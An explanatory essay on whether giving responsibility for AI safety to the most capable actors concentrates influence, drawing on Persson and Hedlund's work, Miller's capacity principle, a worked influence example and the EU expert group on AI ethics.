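# Giving responsibility for AI safety to the most capable actors, and what it does to their power

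## What it means to give responsibility to the most capable

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues something its makers never intended. Parts of that work could fall to the companies that build AI systems, their engineers, governments, international bodies, and the people who use the systems or live with the results. One common approach is to give each task to whoever has the most knowledge, money and control relevant to it. A company that trains the most advanced models knows them better than outsiders do and can change them directly, while a regulator in a small country may lack both the staff and the access to do so.

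Other fields also give responsibility to the most capable actors. Bank supervisors have let large banks calculate their own risk, reasoning that the banks know their loans best. The international nuclear regime gives special duties and seats to the states with the most advanced technology. Climate treaties assign more responsibility to rich countries than to poor ones, under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities".

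Giving responsibility for AI safety to the most capable actors is attractive because it assigns the work to those who can do it. But whoever takes on a task usually needs some power to carry it out, and the most capable actors tend to have plenty already. Giving them this responsibility may make AI safer but also leave fewer people making decisions about it. Erik Persson and Maria Hedlund of Lund University set out this worry in *The future of AI in our hands?* (2022). A way of sharing responsibility can be good for safety and bad for democracy. The project behind Persson and Hedlund's work compared such arrangements by their long-term effects on safety, democracy and the progress of AI, according to the university's *How will different distributions of responsibility affect the long-term development*.

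### Being responsible and having a say

When governments and companies divide up the work of AI safety, they assign what philosophers call forward-looking responsibility, an obligation to ensure some future outcome. Someone responsible for the children this afternoon has this kind of responsibility. Backward-looking responsibility is liability to blame or praise for something that has already happened, and it is what people usually mean when they ask who is responsible for an accident.

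According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel separates five meanings of responsibility. Accountability, blameworthiness and liability are backward-looking, while obligation and responsibility as a virtue, meaning a settled disposition to take care over what might go wrong, are forward-looking. *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* (Hedlund, 2022) describes this kind of obligation as a supervisory role, in which the responsible agent has to make sure that the appropriate steps are taken, whoever takes them, just as a shipowner can be responsible for a safe crossing without steering the ship.

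Backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility can each lead to the other. *The Food Warden*, a paper about keeping synthetic biology safe, treats failing to achieve a result one was responsible for as breaking a moral obligation, so a missed task can lead to blame. Blame can also create a task, as when whoever made a mess has to clean it up. But neither link is automatic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* reports, the political philosopher Robert Goodin points out that the agent who caused a harm is sometimes not the one who can now repair it.

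Most candidates for the job of keeping AI safe are organisations, and philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can be a moral agent at all. Persson and Hedlund suspect that in a deep sense it cannot, since a company has no consciousness and forms no preferences of its own. They treat companies and states as responsible anyway, because law and ordinary speech already do so and because refusing would make no practical difference. That seems good enough for forward-looking responsibility. Blaming a company may require a theory of its guilt, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, giving it a job requires only that it can do something in the world and take responsibility for making things happen.

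In *Responsibilities*, Goodin (2010) distinguishes duties, which dictate actions, from responsibilities, which dictate results. Someone with a duty to lock the door at six has nothing to decide, while someone responsible for the building's security has to work out what security requires and may conclude that other problems matter more than the lock. In discussions of governance, "duty" has a slightly broader meaning, covering anything the responsible actor must do or pay for, whether or not it gains a say in decisions. Decision authority is the right to settle a question for others, for instance what counts as safe or who may use a model. A company can have a duty to pay for an outside test of its model without having any authority over the verdict. It can also have both, when it runs the test, sets the pass mark and announces the result.

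Capability is the knowledge, money, control and political power that an actor can bring to a task. Philosophers mostly call it "ability" or "capacity". Influence is an actor's real power to shape how AI develops and who governs it. Its sources include decision authority, which is the formal one, knowledge that others depend on, and money.

### The strongest swimmer

Any scheme for assigning responsibility has to specify who holds it. In his lectures *Global Justice and Climate Change*, the political theorist David Miller (2008) warns that if the obligation to act falls on "human beings collectively", no particular person or group has a defined obligation, and each can pass the responsibility to someone else. People need a principle that tells each of them what to do.

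In *Distributing Responsibilities*, published in the *Journal of Political Philosophy*, Miller (2001) formulated one candidate for how to distribute responsibility, the capacity principle. It assigns remedial responsibility, the obligation to put a bad situation right, "according to the capacity of each agent to discharge" it. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, a short essay on the article, explains that under this principle, the greater an agent's capacity to help, the stronger the agent's obligation. If a child is drowning and several people are on the beach, the best swimmer seems to have the greatest responsibility to go in.

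Miller objected that the principle blends two factors, effectiveness and cost, which "may not always point in the same direction". Suppose the strongest swimmer is terrified of water, or hates the attention that a rescue brings, while someone else on the beach swims almost as well and would not mind going. It is then no longer obvious that the strongest should go. Miller argued that we must weigh effectiveness against cost before we can tell whose capacity is greatest in the morally relevant sense.

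Ballivian disagrees, and seems to be right about what "capacity" means. If two people have the same chance of saving the child, and one would ruin her work clothes while the other is already in a swimsuit, they have the same capacity and equally strong obligations. Cost is a separate consideration. Fear reduces someone's capacity only if it makes the rescue more likely to fail, for example because the swimmer freezes. Hedlund similarly treats cost as a separate principle, which can sometimes justify choosing an agent who is capable enough but not the most capable.

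The quarrel over the swimmer also applies to AI companies. Suppose a company has the best staff and equipment for finding a dangerous flaw in its own model, but would lose a lot of money by finding one. If the prospect of loss is merely unpleasant, the company is still the most capable tester. If the prospect makes the company search less thoroughly, it works like the swimmer's panic, and by Ballivian's test it lowers the company's capability. So anyone who ranks actors by capability has to consider their incentives as well as their staff and equipment.

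The position principle is closely related to the capacity principle. Under this principle, an agent whose position enables her to act has a responsibility to remedy a bad situation or prevent a future one, whatever she did or did not do in the past. Position and capacity often coincide, but not always. A surgeon ten miles away has more capacity to treat an injured cyclist than the passer-by who saw the fall, but the passer-by is better placed to help. In AI, a university researcher might understand a certain failure better than anyone at the company whose model is about to go on sale, while a junior employee there is in a position to raise the alarm.

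The argument for the position principle is that when a problem is serious and urgent, arguing about whose fault it was wastes time. Hedlund sees a legitimacy problem in this, because the principle can burden someone with no causal connection to the problem. She mentions two ways of softening this objection. Agents who take part in social structures contribute to what those structures produce, so few are wholly unconnected, and the political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that solidarity gives well-placed people a reason to act in any case. For AI, a second legitimacy problem may be more serious, since people may fairly ask why an actor that merely happens to be well placed should decide things on their behalf.

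Keeping AI safe can give an actor power over others, whereas a swimmer who rescues a child has no more say over the beach than before. The rescue is short, everybody agrees on what success looks like, and nobody else has to obey the rescuer. Keeping AI safe goes on for years, people disagree about what success would be, and the actor who does the work may set terms for everyone else.

### Five principles from climate ethics

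Persson and Hedlund asked how much responsibility ordinary people have, as citizens and consumers, to guide AI in a beneficial, safe and democratic direction, and how that responsibility is divided between them and bigger actors. They borrowed five principles that dominate the debate over who should act on climate change: effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability.

If responsibility is assigned by effectiveness, it goes wherever it will achieve the most. Persson and Hedlund take this to mean big companies, influential international organisations and the governments of rich and powerful countries, with individuals' responsibilities also differing greatly. They leave open whether excluding individuals altogether would be more effective still, a question environmental ethicists have not settled either. But they insist that a division of labour people see as grossly unfair will not work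 in practice, however effective it looks on paper. Miller gives the same reason for caring about fairness between states. No world government can force states to cut emissions, so they are likely to comply only if they think their costs are fair, and their governments must then persuade their own citizens.

Equality can mean that everyone carries the same share of the responsibility, which Persson and Hedlund consider out of reach as long as knowledge, money and power are so unequal. It can also mean dividing responsibility in whatever way spreads the risks and benefits of AI most evenly. This second kind of equality gives some of the work to capable actors, because somebody has to bring about the even spread. But Persson and Hedlund expect that involving a larger and more varied set of groups would also help spread the risks and benefits evenly, since more perspectives would inform the decisions.

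Desert normally assigns responsibility for past actions, as in the rule that the polluter pays. AI has already caused some harms that need to be remedied, such as biased algorithms and lost privacy, but Persson and Hedlund are concerned with guiding its future development. They therefore adapt the idea by asking who is creating the risks and possible benefits, and they identify companies, governments and people who work with AI professionally. They acknowledge that these actors are already influential, and that giving them more responsibility on grounds of desert conflicts with equality.

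The climate analogy fits less well when it comes to need. In climate ethics, need usually works as an exemption, so that poor countries pay less or nothing. Persson and Hedlund define need, for AI, as vulnerability to its effects, and find that an exemption seems bad for the vulnerable. If they have no responsibility for the direction of AI, others have an excuse to give them no voice in it. Reversing the principle would give the vulnerable more responsibility, and so more influence over what happens to them. On a third reading, only results matter. Persson and Hedlund adapt Marx's slogan to express this, saying that those most able should guide AI to benefit those most vulnerable to it.

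Ability, finally, is the same as Miller's capacity principle. It favours the same large actors as effectiveness does, for the same reason. Persson and Hedlund add that knowledge of ethics, political science or development studies could matter as much as knowledge of how to train a model, and that the people who have it may not be those usually considered AI experts.

Effectiveness, desert and ability all favour the big actors, while equality and need give reasons to bring in others. This three-to-two count doesn't settle the matter, because the first three overlap. Effectiveness favours big actors because they are able, and ability matters largely because it makes action effective. Miller warns that people too often judge a principle by the result it gives and too seldom by whether it is plausible in its own right. He also notes that negotiators tend to choose the fairness principle that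 suits them best. In climate talks, this gives a rich country a motive to play down its ability to pay, but where responsibility brings power, a rich actor has a motive to advertise its ability.

### From capability to influence

The worry about power rests on a short argument that Persson and Hedlund develop across their discussion of the five principles. Its steps are as follows.

1. Ought implies can. Nobody can have a responsibility to do what they are unable to do, so an actor with little knowledge, money or control cannot have much responsibility for the direction of AI.
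2. Among those who can do the task, the more capable will do it better.
3. Responsibility without influence makes no sense. Whoever assigns a task must also concede the say that the task requires.
4. The most capable actors already have more influence than others.
5. Therefore, assigning responsibility by capability can make an uneven distribution of influence more uneven.

Persson and Hedlund present the conclusion as a risk to weigh against "considerable advantages" in effectiveness. It does not refute the capacity principle, and they do not claim that it does.

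Cutting emissions or paying for sea walls is mostly a cost, so climate policy has to decide how to share a loss. Miller's proposal for climate treaties, which he calls equal sacrifice, would have every society that has lifted its members out of poverty, or could do so, bear the same cost per head in economic growth forgone. Guiding AI also takes time, effort and money, but those who guide it influence how AI develops, which undermines the analogy with climate change. Exempting the weak, which looks generous in climate policy, may therefore shut them out of AI policy. This influence also weakens a standard complaint against the capacity principle, that it punishes people for being able, because people seldom see a say over an important technology as a punishment.

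In both climate policy and AI safety, some responsibilities are burdens and others give power. Setting the worldwide cap on emissions is a form of power, while paying for a safety audit of an AI model is only an expense. The contrast Persson and Hedlund describe is therefore real, but it holds between kinds of task, not between the two fields. People who care about the distribution of influence should worry about the responsibilities that give power.

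The principle that ought implies can is almost beyond dispute, but it establishes less than it seems to. It means that an actor who can do nothing has no responsibility, and it doesn't determine which of the capable actors should go first. Hedlund points out that many candidates may meet this basic requirement, so we need a further principle to choose among them. For example, even if a small country's regulator must be able to do a task to be responsible for it, it doesn't follow that the largest company should do that task.

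**The capable do it better.** Skill at building a model is related to skill at making it safe, but they are not the same. A company may know very well how a system works and have no special insight into whether the people who will live with the system find its risks acceptable. Motivation matters too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser argues that agents' willingness to take up a responsibility depends partly on whether others do their fair share. A company that spends heavily on safety while its rivals spend nothing may not keep it up. The step can still hold for particular tasks, but someone has to check each one.

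Persson and Hedlund use an example to defend the claim that influence must follow responsibility. An association's annual meeting makes the board responsible for keeping the finances in order, but bars it from making any decisions about the association's economic activities. That would be irrational and unfair to the board. The example is convincing for responsibility for results, because little of that responsibility remains if the agent can't use its own judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, giving someone a forward-looking responsibility means letting them use their own judgment about how to bring the result about.

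The most capable actors can be given heavier duties than others, because they are better able to meet them, without gaining relative power. If a law obliges an AI company to report accidents, pay for outside tests or keep its model files secure, the company can comply fully without making decisions for anyone else. Persson and Hedlund's claim does not extend to such duties, or at least their example does not support it there.

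Even an actor responsible for results can have a limited say in what those results should be. Miller describes such an arrangement for climate policy. An international agreement would set a worldwide ceiling on emissions and a target for each country, and an international authority would monitor compliance. Each country would choose how to reach its target, ideally after democratic debate, but could not set the goal on its own. In the AI equivalent, a company would decide how to make a model safe, and someone else would decide how safe it must be.

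An older proposal goes further and separates knowledge from power. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, John Stuart Mill expected ministers to lack specialist knowledge of their own departments. He proposed giving "the effective power, and the full responsibility, to one" and surrounding that person with advisers, each responsible only for the opinion he gives. The advisers, who know the most, then have responsibility that matches their capability, but the minister makes the decision.

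These separations may not stay clean in practice. An adviser whose opinion the minister cannot evaluate has more power than the organisation chart shows. A company that must test its own models will design the tests, and others may come to use them and adopt its idea of a dangerous result. In both cases, a duty brings influence that nobody granted. But such influence varies with the circumstances, and other people can act to limit it. So the third step is strong where the task is to achieve a result that depends on other people's conduct, and weak where the task is to do or pay for a specified thing, and the strength of the conclusion should vary accordingly.

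**Can implies ought.** One short argument for giving responsibility to the most capable is that whoever can keep AI safe ought to do so, which reverses the maxim "ought implies can". Persson and Hedlund reject the reversal as a general rule, remarking that one of the main lessons about technology is that being able to do something is no reason to do it. They accept it to a degree where everyone agrees that something should happen and the only open question is who should do it, and they think guiding AI in a good direction is such a case.

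The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more critical of the general principle, arguing that a group's capacity to prevent a harm is not enough to oblige it to do so. The group may have more urgent harms to prevent, and it may be unfair to expect it to prevent this one given everything else it has to do. Capacity must be weighed alongside fairness, who caused the harm, and what members of a community owe each other.

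The exception that Persson and Hedlund allow has a further difficulty. People agree that AI should go in a good direction mainly because the phrase leaves the direction unspecified. They disagree about specific cases, such as whether to sell a model that helps with biology research but could also help a poisoner. The responsible actor then has to choose among rival wishes rather than carry out a shared one, and being able to build the model gives it no special standing to choose. Persson and Hedlund partly concede this when they say that responsibility may need more specific goals than theirs to be effective.

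Taken literally, the reversed maxim also does not support concentration. If whoever can help ought to help, then everyone with something to contribute has an obligation in proportion to their ability. The strongest actor gains no right to work alone, let alone to keep others out. Persson and Hedlund also limit the role of the most able. They argue that the importance of the task must be weighed against its downsides, so that the most able neither carry an unreasonable share of the burden nor have an unreasonable amount of influence.

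### Raising the weaker actors

Persson and Hedlund argue that ability can change, because people learn and institutions acquire staff and money. This offers a way to avoid choosing between work done well by a few and work done worse by many. Suppose there are reasons other than ability, such as fairness or the protection of vulnerable people, for wanting a certain group to have more responsibility for AI, but the group currently lacks the ability. "Ought implies can" would seem to rule out giving it that responsibility. Persson and Hedlund think the group may then have an obligation to increase its ability, and others, including governments, may have an obligation to help.

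This reply depends on there being an independent reason to spread responsibility, since someone who sees none will see no reason to fund training either. Ability that takes a decade to build is also no use against a danger that arrives in two years, so the case for relying on those who are ready now will always be stronger when a danger is urgent. The reply works better against the claim that less capable actors must be excluded permanently.

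Giving responsibility to the most capable also has to take account of the many people affected by AI who are not organised. Patients whose hospital uses automated diagnosis, or job applicants ranked by a program, have no office and no way of making decisions together. As a first step, the philosopher Frank Hindriks proposes that individuals who can prevent a harm only by acting together have a duty to approach others, persuade them to contribute, and become part of a collective action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this proposal promising. For the weaker parties to AI policy, getting organised is probably the easiest way to become more capable.

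In an example with invented numbers, three actors, A, B and C, hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the influence over some technology. They have to carry out a safety task made up of many small pieces, and they succeed on 90%, 60% and 30% of the pieces they attempt. The pieces could be split equally, split in proportion to ability (50% to A, 33% to B and 17% to C), or all given to A. The example links responsibility to influence by multiplying each actor's influence by 1 plus half its share of the task, then rescaling so that the total is again 100%.

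| Way of dividing the task | Shares of A / B / C (%) | Success rate | Influence of A / B / C afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.60 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| In proportion to ability | 50 / 33 / 17 | 0.70 | 62 / 29 / 9 |
| Everything to A | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.90 | 69 / 23 / 8 |

The success rates are weighted averages. For the proportional division, the rate is 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.6 + 0.17 × 0.3 = 0.70. The influence figures are A's 60 times 1.25, B's 30 times about 1.17 and C's 10 times about 1.08, each divided by the total of the three products. Equal division leaves everyone's share of influence unchanged, because everyone's influence grows by the same factor.

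A shift from 60 to 62 is probably negligible for a single task. But safety work is repetitive, and the damage builds up with repetition. If the three actors divide ten such tasks in this way, one after another, A ends up with about 77% of the influence, B with 19% and C with 3%.

If training, money or better access raises C's success rate from 0.3 to 0.6, equal division succeeds 0.70 of the time and proportional division 0.73, so the gap between them falls from 0.10 to 0.03. This illustrates Persson and Hedlund's reply that helping the weakest actor reduces how much success is lost by dividing responsibility fairly. Some loss remains, because giving everything to A would still succeed 0.90 of the time, 0.20 more than equal division.

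The most questionable assumption in the example is the figure of one half, which represents how much influence actors gain from doing the work. If it were zero, as it might be for pure duties, the proportional division would still achieve 0.70, and influence would stay at 60, 30 and 10. The averages may also mislead, because they suit a task in which each successful piece does some good by itself. If a single failure can ruin everything, the weakest participant matters far more than an average suggests, and the case becomes much stronger both for keeping C out and for making C more capable.

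No one knows the true value of that one half for AI, and it surely differs from one arrangement to the next. It depends on the arrangement's counterweights, meaning whatever limits the influence a responsible actor gains, such as an outside audit, a shared vote or help for weaker actors. Only actual arrangements can show how large it is, and the same four questions apply to a committee of technical experts, a company that writes its own safety rules, a bank that models its own risk and a state with nuclear technology:

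- How did those who assigned the responsibility judge capability?
- What duties, and what decision authority, came with it?
- How well did the responsible actors do the task?
- Who gained or lost influence, and what checked them?

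## Technical experts: the EU's expert group on AI, 2018–2019

In March 2018 the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, invited applications for a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The group was to write ethics guidelines for AI and then recommend policies and investments. The Commission had planned for at most 30 members. It received nearly 500 applications and appointed 52 people, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). Thirty were men and 22 were women. VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* listed Google, IBM, Bosch and BMW among the companies represented.

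The group first met in June 2018 and published draft guidelines that December. After consulting the public, it released its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper that set out possible laws and asked for comments. On 21 April 2021 it proposed the regulation that later became the AI Act (EU Monitor, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206*, 2021).

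The Commission applied a mild version of the capacity principle by choosing members for their knowledge of AI. The members could not make law, but they wrote an early official account of what Europe should accept from AI, and the fight over that text shows how much influence an advisory role can have.

### Half the seats

In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the group's 52 members, or 26 including those from lobby associations. Four members were ethics experts, and none was an academic specialist in data protection. Ursula Pachl, who sat in the group for the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that the software company SAP in effect had three representatives there: its own AI expert, the lobby association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

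The ethicist Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops they proposed four: research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, identifying people automatically by their faces, and covert AI systems. By Klöver and Fanta's account, industry members then got the phrase "red lines" and the word "non-negotiable" removed from the whole document. The guidelines instead describe "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document. Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*, a set of slides for a panel at the European Parliament, called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated".

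Most of this account comes from members who lost the argument. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, whom Pachl blamed for the deletion, declined to comment. Half the seats is not a majority, but getting something deleted did not require one. Under the European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, the group was to adopt its texts by consensus, or by simple majority if it came to a vote. Adding a sentence by consensus takes nearly everyone's agreement, so a determined minority can keep one out. The consensus rule therefore favours whoever wants fewer commitments, which on the red lines was industry.

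Breton (2022), answering a parliamentary question for the Commission, defended the group's mix of members. After some replacements, the group ended with 50 members: 23 from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies. The Commission wanted companies of different types, sizes and sectors because the group's work covered research, business and investment as well as ethics. That is a decent reason to include many companies when the subject is investment, but a poor one for ethics guidelines, which would restrain the companies' own conduct.

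### Sixteen documents

Maria Hedlund, a political scientist at Lund, studied whom the EU was making responsible for AI and how that would affect them. For *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, she read 16 documents from between May 2016 and April 2021: seven from the Commission, five from the European Parliament, three from the expert group and one from the EU's permanent ethics advisers. She skimmed them for relevant passages, then reread those passages with the position, contribution and benefit principles in mind. Under the contribution principle, whoever helped to cause a problem should put it right, and under the benefit principle, whoever profits from something should deal with its bad effects.

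These principles could in theory apply to different people. Hedlund concludes that in AI they often all apply to the technical experts, who built the technology, stand to gain from it and know how to change it. She adds that people who fit this description also dominated the policy process, so those who were going to receive responsibility helped decide how much there would be and what kind.

Hedlund found that the documents treated competition as the primary value. The Commission wrote in 2017 that no measure should "stifle innovation", and in 2021 it still promised an "innovation-friendly" legal framework. The expert group offered "responsible competitiveness" as a way for Europe to lead the world in AI, which Hedlund reads as turning ethics into a means of competing. She also points to a conflict between managing risks and competing that the Commission never openly settled. Finding and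 managing risks costs a company money, which makes it less competitive, and a company expected to help Europe compete has less room to spend on risks.

This kind of evidence is limited because one person selected and interpreted the passages, and because official wording shows how a government wants to present its policy better than it shows which consideration took priority when two conflicted. Hedlund's conclusion about competition is plausible, but it concerns how the policy was presented.

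Her findings on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas, are easier to check because the text changed between versions. The Commission had refused in 2017 to take up "speculative" issues, but the expert group's draft of December 2018 warned that self-improving general AI could conflict with keeping responsibility in human hands. The April 2019 version said only that some members considered such systems a possible long-term concern and many others considered them unrealistic. The White Paper and the 2021 proposal omitted the subject and covered only risks that people could "reasonably" anticipate in the near future.

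Hedlund attributes the disappearance of the long-term concerns mainly to politicians and officials, who prefer problems that fall within their terms of office. She also thinks industry members probably preferred problems with a technical fix. Klöver and Fanta report a cause unrelated to industry. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to leave the group if the long-term concerns stayed in. So on this issue two academics could do what the company bloc did on red lines. The European Commission has since taken up the subject, at least in part. When it sought a scientific panel on general-purpose AI, it asked for people who understood "emerging systemic risks" and could alert its AI Office to them.

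### From "best placed" to deciding what is right

In the White Paper, the Commission said that each legal obligation should fall on the actors "best placed" to address the risk in question. Developers are best placed while they are building a system. Once a hospital or an employer is using it, the developer may have little control, so the obligation should pass to the user organisation, which EU documents call the deployer. The Commission treated the question of who compensates people for harm separately. Hedlund recognises the position principle in this rule, which seems a sensible way to allocate duties because the people who ran a training process can document it better than anyone else.

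Problems arise when the duty is to make a system ethical. The expert group endorsed "ethics by design", the idea that engineers can build norms into an AI system's algorithms and architecture. To do that, an engineer needs to know precisely what the norm requires, and guidelines that call for fairness or respect for autonomy are not that precise. The person writing the specification will usually have to decide what the norm requires.

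In an invented example, 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and the program that decides can tell exactly who would repay. In group A 60 people would, and in group B 30 would. If the program lends to everyone who would repay, it approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B. If the designer wants equal approval rates and the bank still makes 90 loans, the program approves 45 people from each group. It then refuses 15 people in group A who would have repaid and lends to 15 in group B who will not. Either version could be called fair. Better engineering won't settle the choice, because the program already predicts repayment perfectly. People who care about rewarding reliability will want the first version, people who care about closing a gap between groups will want the second, and an engineer has no special authority to decide between them.

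Other design choices work the same way. Under the guidelines, people should be able to demand an explanation when an AI system has a decisive effect on their lives, but Klöver and Fanta note that designing a system to be explainable can make it less accurate. If designers are responsible for building ethically, they also decide how much accuracy a patient should give up for an explanation she can understand, unless someone else has already decided.

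Hedlund considers the defence that technology always embodies judgments, so engineers make value choices whether or not anyone asks them to, and ethics by design might at least bring those choices into the open. This is right, but only if designers publish their choices in a form that others can understand and contest. A duty to build in values doesn't include publishing the choices, so lawmakers would have to require that separately.

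In a 2021 global survey that Hedlund cites, 91.7% of software developers were men. A few large companies also dominate the world market in AI. Letting designers make value choices therefore gives that power to a fairly uniform group, many of whom work for firms that are already powerful. Much can go wrong even if the code is perfectly ethical, because a well-designed system can still serve an unethical business or help a government oppress people.

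Hedlund contrasts the specific things the EU asked of designers, such as keeping data and processes traceable, with general obligations such as making AI ethical. Traceability mostly gives developers more work rather than more influence, while the general obligations let them shape the technology. This supports the distinction between duties and decision authority, because a vaguer obligation leaves more for the responsible party to decide.

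### Answering for side effects

If experts have this much control over design, how far does their responsibility extend? A programmer is clearly answerable for code that breaks, but responsibility is harder to settle when the code works.

The Lund project's argument for extending responsibility to those cases starts from the philosopher of science Heather Douglas, who holds that scientists must weigh the consequences of being wrong before they make a claim. During an epidemic, wrongly saying that masks work and wrongly saying that they don't cause different kinds of damage. Somebody has to compare these errors and decide how much uncertainty is acceptable, and scientists can do it best. The Lund argument applies the same reasoning to engineers and developers, whose knowledge is just as specialised and as hard for outsiders to acquire. It then extends the reasoning from errors to harm from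 technology that does exactly what its makers intended.

Experts can fail in their responsibilities through recklessness, by ignoring a side effect they have seen, or through negligence, by never looking for one. A reckless person knows that an action puts others at unjustified risk and does it anyway, like a driver who speeds for fun, though speeding to get an injured passenger to hospital may be justified. A negligent person does not know of the risk but should have thought about it.

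Recommender algorithms are the main example. They choose which posts, videos or search results to show people based on what those people have liked, shared or searched for before. Their purpose is to keep people on a platform so that the company can sell advertising, and they do this well. But someone who doubts vaccines and searches for "vaccination" may get results that discourage it, which suits the user but is bad for public health. If millions of people mostly see views they already hold, they will find it harder to argue with each other or to tolerate disagreement. The size of this effect is contested, and some of the evidence comes from simulated users. The example still illustrates how an algorithm could cause harm without malfunctioning.

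According to the Lund argument, experts such as programmers are responsible for making a reasonable effort to foresee how their work will affect safety and democracy, even when neither the law nor their manager asks them to. The argument doesn't settle how much an employee should sacrifice for this. A programmer who tells her boss that the product is bad for public debate may be risking her job, and anyone else whose work has bad side effects could face the same risk by speaking up.

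The word "foreseeable" raises a further difficulty, because outsiders mostly cannot judge what an expert could have known. This is a version of what the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls the novice/expert problem. An expert would be responsible only if she admitted that she could have seen the harm coming, so experts would in effect decide whether to excuse themselves.

Making experts responsible for finding out, as in the Lund argument, helps with this because a harm that nobody looked for no longer counts as unforeseeable. The duty also gives outsiders something to check. They may not be able to tell whether a competent engineer would have predicted polarisation, but they can ask what the company tested and when, who warned it, and what it did next. A court or a journalist can answer these questions from the company's records without knowing how to write a recommender algorithm, but only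 if the company keeps records and someone outside can get them.

Twitter commissioned a study of whether its own ranking favoured some political views. The researchers analysed millions of tweets and compared how far political content spread in timelines ranked by the algorithm and in timelines that showed the newest tweets first. The algorithm amplified political content, and it amplified the political right more than the left. The study could not fully explain why, but Twitter published the result anyway in the autumn of 2021.

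In the same months Frances Haugen, a computer scientist and former product manager at Facebook, testified to the US Senate and the European Parliament. She said that Facebook's recommendations amplified division and extremism and harmed children, and that the company's leaders knew this from their own research but misled the public, governments and shareholders. Facebook rejected her account, and her testimony alone does not prove it. If she was right, though, the leaders could not claim that the harm was unforeseeable, and outsiders learned what the leaders knew only because someone with access disclosed it.

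Twitter deserves only limited credit, since it chose the question, decided whether to publish, and kept full control over whether to change the algorithm. Its openness gave outsiders the knowledge they were missing, but no authority over decisions. A duty to run and publish such studies would provide that knowledge without depending on the goodwill of a particular management or the courage of an employee.

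### The problem of many hands

A programmer working on a recommender system writes only a small part of it. Colleagues write other parts, a manager sets the goal, and investors and advertisers want growth. Philosophers call it the problem of many hands when a group can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but no individual member meets the conditions for responsibility. Hedlund gives the example of several contractors who each handle a separate part of one project, where each is responsible for her own part but none can reasonably be held responsible for the whole. Unless someone is responsible for the whole, nobody has a reason to prevent harm in advance.

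People who build AI describe something similar. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an interview study, one developer described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with layers that spread responsibility thin. Another told his peers that they could not push responsibility onto the data. This layering has increased as companies build products on other companies' models. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, describes an "accountability horizon" beyond which practitioners cannot see the decisions others made upstream, so it becomes less clear who is responsible.

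Assigning responsibility to organised groups partly solves this problem. A company has rules and procedures for making decisions, so it can carry responsibility as a single body, while a loose network of freelancers and suppliers cannot. One suggestion in the Lund argument is to treat AI experts as a profession, with collective duties like those of nurses or doctors. If we define a profession's knowledge as what its members would know if they all shared their knowledge with each other, it is far greater than any one member's. The profession may then be able to foresee side effects that no individual could.

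AI experts may not meet the condition in that definition. They work for rival companies and sign confidentiality agreements, so much of their knowledge is never pooled. They also lack much of what other professions use to enforce their duties. A medical council can take away a doctor's licence, but no comparable body can stop a programmer from programming. Treating experts as a profession would require institutions for sharing knowledge and disciplining members, and those institutions would hold considerable power over AI.

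Experts hold governments as well as developers responsible for addressing AI risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists rated how responsible different actors were for addressing each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI scored highest. Governments, regulators and standards bodies had median ratings of 4 to 5 for most kinds of risk, while users and affected people were rated "moderate" at most. The survey defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. An actor who could do little would therefore score low whatever the raters thought it was owed, so the low ratings for affected people don't show how much say they should have.

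High ratings also do not ensure that anyone takes up the work. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found no apparent relationship between the risks for which these experts held companies most responsible and the risks that large companies publicly acknowledge.

### Influence as a reason for responsibility

*Distribution of responsibility for AI development* (Hedlund and Persson, 2025) examines whether people with influence over AI accept that influence makes them responsible. It draws on qualitative interviews about safety and democracy with people at research institutions, private companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations. Their answers differed, but influence came up as an important basis for assigning responsibility, and several interviewees thought of responsibility in terms of the concrete measures it would involve.

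It is encouraging if influential people think that influence brings obligations. But if responsibility also brings influence, the reasoning is circular and gives no one new a role. The interviewees' interest in concrete measures may be more useful, because such a measure can give people a duty without giving them a say in decisions.

### Would a wider group of experts do?

*Forward-looking expert responsibility for AI development* (Hedlund, 2024) describes the dilemma that society needs expert knowledge, but relying on it may compromise democratic values. One reply builds on Persson and Hedlund's point that experts need not be engineers. People whose benefits or job applications depend on an algorithm also know things about it that its designers don't. If capability includes this knowledge, choosing the most capable actors no longer means choosing the AI industry.

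Expertise relevant to AI includes more than technical knowledge, and a broader mix of experts would have improved the EU group. A data protection scholar would have known things that a third member connected to SAP did not. But the Commission had defined expertise broadly from the start. Its criteria for relevant competence listed law, fundamental rights, ethics, consumer protection, social science and philosophy alongside technology and business. The group still had four ethicists and 26 industry and lobby representatives, because the criteria allowed breadth without requiring any particular balance.

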